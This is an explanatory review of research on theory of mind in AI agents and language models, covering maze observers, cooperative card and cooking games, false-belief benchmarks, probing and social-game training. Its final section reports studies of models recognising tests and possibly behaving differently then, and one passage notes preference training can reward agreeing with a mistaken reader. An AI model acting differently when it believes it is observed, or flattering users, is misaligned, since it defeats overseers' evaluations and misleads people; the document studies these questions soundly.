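In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer network only to predict what other agents would do. It watched a few episodes of an agent moving around a simulated maze and then had to predict the same agent's behaviour in a new episode. One part of the network summarised the agent's past behaviour, another summarised the current episode, and a third used both summaries to make predictions.

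In the false-belief test, the observed agents had to visit a marked square before collecting their favourite object. When an agent reached the square, the objects occasionally changed places. The agent could see only a five-by-five window around itself, so it noticed a swap within two squares but missed one further away. An agent that missed the swap went back towards where it had last seen its object, as a person with a false belief would.

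The observer saw the whole maze, including the swaps that the agent missed. It still predicted that agents would mostly change course after a nearby swap and carry on after a distant one. This worked for 40 agents it had never watched before, although it overestimated how much distant swaps influenced them.

*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a test of a related network, ToMnet-N, and attributes the network's success mainly to patterns in its training data, about 10% of which were false-belief scenarios. This doesn't fully explain the 2018 result, because Rabinowitz and colleagues found much the same pattern in an observer that had never seen a swap during training.

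A simpler rule might explain this result, however. The agents could see only what was near them, so the observer could have learned that agents respond to nearby things and otherwise keep going. One test would be to hide a nearby swap behind a wall inside the five-by-five window. An observer that used only distance would still expect the agent to react.

In another version, agents differed in how far they could see, and the observer had to infer this from their past behaviour. Its internal summaries grouped agents by range of vision and favourite object. Blind agents and those with a three-by-three window were easy to tell apart, but those with seven-by-seven and nine-by-nine windows overlapped. The observer had evidently learned something about how agents' vision affects their behaviour, but it could always see the whole maze, whereas an animal watching a rival usually has a limited view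 itself.

Researchers can also train AI systems directly in perspective taking. In *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained a system to predict an opponent's view and behaviour in visual hide-and-seek, up to 25 seconds ahead. Its success shows that a network can learn the skill when trained for it, but not that it would have learned it through competition.

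### Private conventions

Cooperative training can reward agents for understanding their partners, but it often allows a shortcut. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Players try to build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can give one another limited hints, and a good hint depends on what the other player can't see.

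Many Hanabi programs learn through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself and can develop private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint about blue cards that means "play your leftmost card". This works very well with a partner that learned the same code, but *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that separate training runs with similar scores could develop very different conventions.

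Researchers measure this problem by pairing agents from separate training runs. In *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), one self-play program scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with programs that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The researchers had picked that program because it did well with such partners, so others would probably have lost more points. The paper's method, Other-Play, discourages arbitrary codes by using known symmetries of the game, such as its interchangeable colours. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that in three-player games, Other-Play agents' scores still fell from 23.98 to 17.36 when the partners came from different runs.

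All these figures measure only behaviour, and a low score with strangers doesn't always mean that the agents have incompatible codes. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the animal. He could succeed with any Alice by checking whether the number is odd or even, but agents trained in pairs failed with strangers because Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own partner used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got every answer right.

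The researchers found the same problem in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. In one kitchen, agents scored 163 with their training partner and 59 with agents from other training runs. The researchers then trained new agents that still played only with themselves but started from a wider range of situations. These scored 184 with themselves and 140 with agents from other runs, so much of the original failure came from unfamiliar situations. In another kitchen, the gap between the two scores shrank less, from 118 points to 71.

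Gessler and colleagues therefore designed kitchens in which partners had to share information. In one kitchen, only one cook could see the recipe, and it could press a button to show the recipe to its partner for a small score penalty. Self-play agents avoided the penalty by inventing signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on the counter. They scored 154 together but −55 with unfamiliar partners, often because they delivered the wrong dish. Training from varied starting situations raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −17. The best method, which trained an agent with a set of different partners and earlier versions of them, reached 46.

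### When a partner is worth working out

Varied partners change what it pays to learn. Suppose half of all partners are good at preparing ingredients and half at serving soup. A team makes ten soups if the partner has the right job and four if it has the wrong one. An agent that always meets the same partner can learn one fixed assignment and make ten soups without working anything out. With both kinds of partner, a fixed assignment averages

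(10 + 4) / 2 = 7 soups,

whereas an agent that works out which partner it has can still make ten. If it has no influence over who does what, knowing its partner's strengths gains it nothing.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents in the cooking game Overcooked under three conditions. The agents had a memory but no component designed to model others. In the main condition, partners differed in how quickly they could do each job, and the agent could tell its partner which job to do. In the other two conditions, the agent either trained with the same partner throughout or trained with varied partners it couldn't direct.

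Agents trained with varied partners they could direct made more soup with new partners than agents trained with one partner, and assigned jobs more sensibly. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through, output dropped, then recovered as the agent changed the assignment. Two of the five speeds in the test had also appeared in training, so the test partners weren't all completely new.

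The researchers also used probes to look for the partner's speed in the agents' memories, testing them with 46 partners. At the start of a game the probes did no better than chance, but they improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. They worked best for agents trained with varied partners they could direct. They worked worst for agents that couldn't direct their partners, which stored less information than even agents trained with one partner. Training with varied partners therefore wasn't enough to produce a detailed record of the partner, because the agents also had to be able to use that record.

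Probes worked to some extent in all three conditions, which is a reason for caution, because an agent that remembers how quickly soup is appearing carries information about its partner's speed whether or not it treats this as a fact about the partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues don't report changing the stored information to see whether the agent then assigns the jobs differently. The partner's speed is also simpler than what the partner can see or know.

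Another version removed the agent's view of its partner. These "blind" agents received only information about their own square, position and load, yet those trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups on average, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner. An agent can evidently adjust to a partner it can't see by using the results of their joint work, much as a dog might adjust to its owner without considering what the owner sees.

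Training in varied environments, not just with varied partners, can also prepare an agent for strangers. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents trained through self-play in a huge variety of kitchens did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with varied partners. This fits the finding that many failures come from unfamiliar situations. *PopGen* (2026) found that more diverse training partners raised scores with new ones, although the gains levelled off after about four partners. Self-play agents scored zero with their worst partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both partners and environments, and did better than earlier methods with unfamiliar agents and with programs that imitate human players. These results measure performance with strangers, which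 can improve without the agent modelling what its partner knows.

Experiments on games with mixed motives show that having to infer what kind of opponent they face can also affect whether agents cooperate. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each game lasted 100 rounds. Agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies, and were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

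These agents learned to cooperate. They ended up defecting when the researchers told them whom they were facing or trained them only against other learners. All these results held across ten training runs. The agents trained only against other learners also missed some preliminary training against the simple programs, so that comparison is less well controlled than the first.

Weis and colleagues traced the effect in stages. Agents trained against the simple programs learned to identify an opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. Another agent could exploit this by steering them into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such exploiters met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The researchers measured the agents' behaviour but did not examine their internal states, so we don't know how the agents represented their opponents. The agents inferred strategies from earlier moves,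 and neither player had anything to see or hide.

None of these results shows whether competition or cooperation is better at making an agent consider what others see, because the games differ in too many other ways. A direct comparison would keep the same grid, barriers and food and change only the reward:

reward for A = food eaten by A + k × food eaten by B

At k = −1 the agents are pure rivals, and at k = 1 they share everything. Experimenters could train agents at several values of k, probe each agent's network for information about what the other agent can see, and then alter that information to test whether the agent's choices change.

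## Language models and the modelling of other minds

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting text. In the first stage of training, which developers call pretraining, it receives passages that people have written and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −ln p(the word that actually came next)

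Suppose that in a story Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Ben then moves them to a shelf. When Anna comes back for her keys, the writer will probably have her look in the drawer. A model that tracks only where the keys are might give "drawer" a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30, while one that also tracks what Anna saw might give it 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Human writing has many people in it who don't know what the reader knows, so tracking what characters have seen often lowers a model's loss.

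The model isn't competing with Anna or helping her, and it gains nothing if she finds her keys. In this it is like the observer network that only watched agents in a maze. But that network saw the whole maze, while a language model gets only what a writer chose to mention.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) applies a similar argument to the writers themselves. What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a model can predict a document better by inferring these from the text so far. A customer who thinks a parcel is lost will write a different letter from one who knows a neighbour has it.

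But pretraining rewards good predictions however the model makes them. Characters in stories usually look for things where they left them, and writers often use words such as "unaware" or "thought" when somebody is mistaken. A model could use these patterns to predict most passages well without tracking who saw what, just as a jay could get most of the benefit of understanding its rivals from a simple habit.

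Developers then train the model further. In one common method, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. People tend to prefer explanations that suit what they already know, so this method rewards modelling the reader, but it can also reward agreeing with a reader who is wrong. Another method rewards the model for completing tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. The computer has no beliefs to model, but this training encourages models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which helps them keep track of other people's beliefs.

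### False beliefs and a transparent bag

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models did about as well as children on false-belief stories. For a later version of the work, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how Tomer Ullman challenged the early results. In one standard story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 did not account for how this changed what the person believed.

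The experiments with jays and dogs used the same kind of control, replacing an opaque barrier with a transparent one. GPT-3.5's failure suggests that it was responding to a familiar story rather than to what the person could see. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and GPT-4 later matched or exceeded people on a wider set of tests. However, other researchers found that small changes to the stories could still lower models' scores.

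Most of these tests also specify who was in the room, so the model doesn't have to work out a line of sight. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) distinguishes judging whether a person can see something from judging how it looks to that person. The raven and dog experiments mostly concern the first judgement, and a written story often states the answer to it.

### Mouldy crisps

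Knowing that somebody is unaware of a fact is useful only if it affects what one predicts or does. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers later added newer models, including GPT-5 from 2025:

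| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o's score of 15% on a two-way question can't come from guessing, which would average 50%. The model consistently judged people by facts that only the reader knew. This resembles the egocentric strategy that dogs may use.

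The results on the middle question have another possible explanation. Writers seldom mention mould unless a character is going to find it, so a system trained on stories might predict that Mary will notice it at the till. This can't explain the results in the last column, because that question states that she paid.

Reminding a model of its own answer about Mary's awareness helped a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging it. GPT-4o improved too, but still judged only 42.2% of cases correctly. Asking models to think step by step helped less, because their reasoning could leave out what the person knew. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox but cannot see the venomous snake inside. GPT-4o reasoned about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control.

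*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports an even larger gap in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model recognised what people knew in 99.4% of cases but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. A reminder raised its score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%. A solved example raised that score to 66.0% but lowered its score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%, so the example can't have taught it a general way of using what people know.

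Gu and colleagues had tested the same model on the same stories and reported 88.1% for awareness, 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for judgement. The two teams' results must differ because they asked or scored the questions differently, so the exact size of any one model's gap means little. Both teams still found a large gap.

These models could often use the relevant fact when reminded of it. But recognising that Mary's ignorance matters is a large part of the skill, and ravens get no reminder that a rival was behind a curtain.

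### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested action more directly with a written game partly inspired by the chimpanzee food contests. The model plays in a team of two against another pair. It reads about players entering and leaving a room while others move objects between containers, and learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can ask or tell a player something for a half-point penalty, or pass without a penalty.

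Telling the teammate the truth raises the score from 0 to 0.5 (1 − 0.5) if the teammate has a false belief, but lowers it from 1 to 0.5 if the teammate is already right. The score is therefore highest when the model helps only a mistaken teammate.

Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while some newer ones matched the people at judging what a teammate knew. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect, and older ones also did well at judging what others knew.

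Ackerman also asked six models, again without written reasoning, what a mistaken teammate believed was in the container, and they were right 99.7% of the time. In the game, a similar group of models chose the right action in only 64.3% of the trials that contrasted true and false beliefs. These figures measure slightly different things, because the game also included teammates who were right. The models often told these teammates the answer anyway, and a model that always told its teammate the answer would score 50%. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, the score rose to 97.4%, so the models understood the rules. They had trouble extracting that information from the story and using it in a single step.

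Adding events to a story had little effect on these models' scores, but adding changes in what a character knew lowered them. A model that relied only on familiar wording shouldn't show this pattern, so the pattern is some of the better evidence that newer models keep track of others' beliefs.

The models were worst at recognising their own ignorance. If the player had left the room while others stayed behind, an object might have been moved, and the right choice was to ask. Without written reasoning, every model stayed close to chance on this task, though people found it no harder than the other tasks. With written reasoning, several recent models did as well as people. Animals seem to have the opposite difficulty, since they may rely on their own view when judging another's. A model has only a text, with no view of the room, and it may treat that text as complete.

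In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played repeated games against computer opponents. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer that adapts to the player's choices decides whether to inspect. GPT-5's average payoff didn't differ significantly from people's. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 did better than people and adjusted to opponents that reasoned at different depths, similar to the levels in the simulated games of hide and seek.

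Weaker models earned more in the employee game when the researchers told them to predict the employer's choice first. Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance, and DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance. The instruction may have helped these two models by making them less repetitive and therefore harder to exploit, since players across the groups tended to earn more when they changed their choice more often. GPT-4.1's results are better evidence of insight because it predicted the employer's choice better than chance.

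### Looking for beliefs inside the network

A model's answers can't show whether it reached them by tracking beliefs, so researchers have also examined its internal activity. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used linear probes to look in this activity for what a character in a story believes and what an all-knowing reader would believe. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), probes on two small models could distinguish the two, so the networks contained information about the character's belief as well as about the facts.

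To test whether a model uses such information, researchers can alter the activity while the model reads, a method they call steering:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

Steering the two small models along the direction that the probe associates with a particular belief changed their performance on belief questions. According to the survey, representations of beliefs improve with a model's size and with training to follow instructions. However, the representation of a character's belief is less stable than that of the reader's, and can shift with changes in wording that shouldn't matter.

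The effect of steering can be hard to interpret. Ivan Chulo and Ananya Joshi, in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used it to raise the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 32.5% to 46.7% on 1,000 questions about beliefs. Questions in this benchmark normally offer two answers. If these did, the steered model still scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the improvement could have come from disrupting a tendency to choose the wrong answer. Chulo and Joshi also found more activity associated with emotions and less associated with questioning. They concluded that emotional understanding produces the better answers, but the change in activity may have accompanied the improvement without causing it.

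*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest intervention, in a much simpler setting. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict two small automata that responded to each other. Each automaton had a hidden state that the network could infer only from the automaton's behaviour. The network kept its estimate of each state in a separate part of its activity. When the researchers replaced one estimate with one from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those implied by the new estimate. The replacement worked less well for some other pairs of automata.

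Keeping a separate estimate for each agent requires fewer numbers, much as an internal state reduces the number of links in Whiten's count. If five agents can each be in one of three hidden states, tracking every combination requires 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while tracking each agent separately requires 5 × 2 = 10. This saving could lead a network that predicts several interacting agents to represent them one by one, even if nobody rewards it for doing so. But the automata had no beliefs about the world, true or false, so the experiment shows only that a network can keep track of which agent is which.

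A stronger test of a language model would be to change its representation of what Mary knows and then ask it all three questions from *SimpleToM*. If the three answers depend on a single internal state, they should all change together, while the answer to whether the crisps are mouldy should stay the same.

### Training by play and by puzzle

Developers can also reward a language model directly for understanding others, for example by training it on false-belief puzzles. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) did this with nested questions, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the keys are. A model with about 7 billion parameters reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for GPT-4o. It was trained on questions with up to three levels of nesting, but it also improved on questions with four.

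A model with only 0.5 billion connections also rose from 23.8% to 85.8% on the four-level questions. A model that small is more likely to have found a regularity in how the puzzles are built than to have learned a general skill. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) trained a small model on combinations of three sets of puzzles, tested it on others, and concluded that what it learned did not generalise.

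Playing against others might teach more, because opponents and partners don't follow a template. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, used games in which some players have a secret role. In Werewolves, for example, the villagers talk and vote to find the werewolves among them. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, to imitate the moves stronger models had made in games they won. The model then played one seat, with copies of its earlier version as teammates and the larger Gemma-3-27B as the opposing team. It played each starting arrangement eight times, and training made its choices in the more successful games more likely. The reward depended on winning or losing, with a penalty for moves in the wrong format.

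Imitation raised the model's win rate on the three training games from 33% to 57%, and play raised it to 81%. On three games it had never played, imitation made almost no difference, but play raised the rate from 40% to 54%.

This second gain is less certain than the first. When the researchers repeated the training, the win rate on the new games reached 51% early and then fell to 38%, slightly below where it had started. Ten shorter runs averaged 46%, and all ten improved on the starting point. Some of the skill probably carries over, but 54% is a high estimate of how much. Longer training also made the models' messages formulaic.

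The researchers also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never met. Over all six games, its win rates before and after training by play depended on which side it was on:

| Side | Against Gemma | Against the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden player | 44% → 61% | 41% → 57% |
| Staying hidden | 52% → 74% | 38% → 38% |

The model's improvement at finding the hidden player carried over almost completely to the new opponent, but its improvement at staying hidden did not carry over at all. The model had apparently learned what Gemma tended to miss, just as agents trained with a single partner learn that partner's conventions.

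Even the transferable part may not involve tracking what others know. The trained models told teammates more, checked claims against public evidence and voted together. A team can find a hidden player by doing these things consistently. Testing the models on Ackerman's game before and after training would show whether they had also become better at acting on what another player believes.

Other researchers have used simpler games to improve models' general reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) reported such an improvement after training models by self-play on two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Stratagem* (2026) argues, however, that rewarding only wins can teach models things that apply only to one game, such as that a king beats a queen. It reports gains in mathematics and programming from a method that favours more general reasoning. Neither result is much evidence that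 the models got better at modelling other minds, since a model can get better at mathematics by playing cards without learning what its opponent can see.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models also show signs of recognising that they are being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported this of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes of internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined, though the two kinds of prompt may also differ in style. The ability seems to grow with a model's size, but its effect on behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews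 experiments in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. If recognising a test changes what a model does, a good test result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

A language model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can be compared with a dog that leaves food alone while a person is watching. In both cases, behaviour may depend only on cues that go with observation. But the dog responds to a particular person who is there and may stop it within seconds, while the model has only text to go on and recognises a kind of situation, which it could have learned about from written descriptions of tests. Experimenters can also observe how the dog behaves once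 the person has left the room. A model has no equally clear unwatched condition, because people can record an ordinary conversation and read it later.
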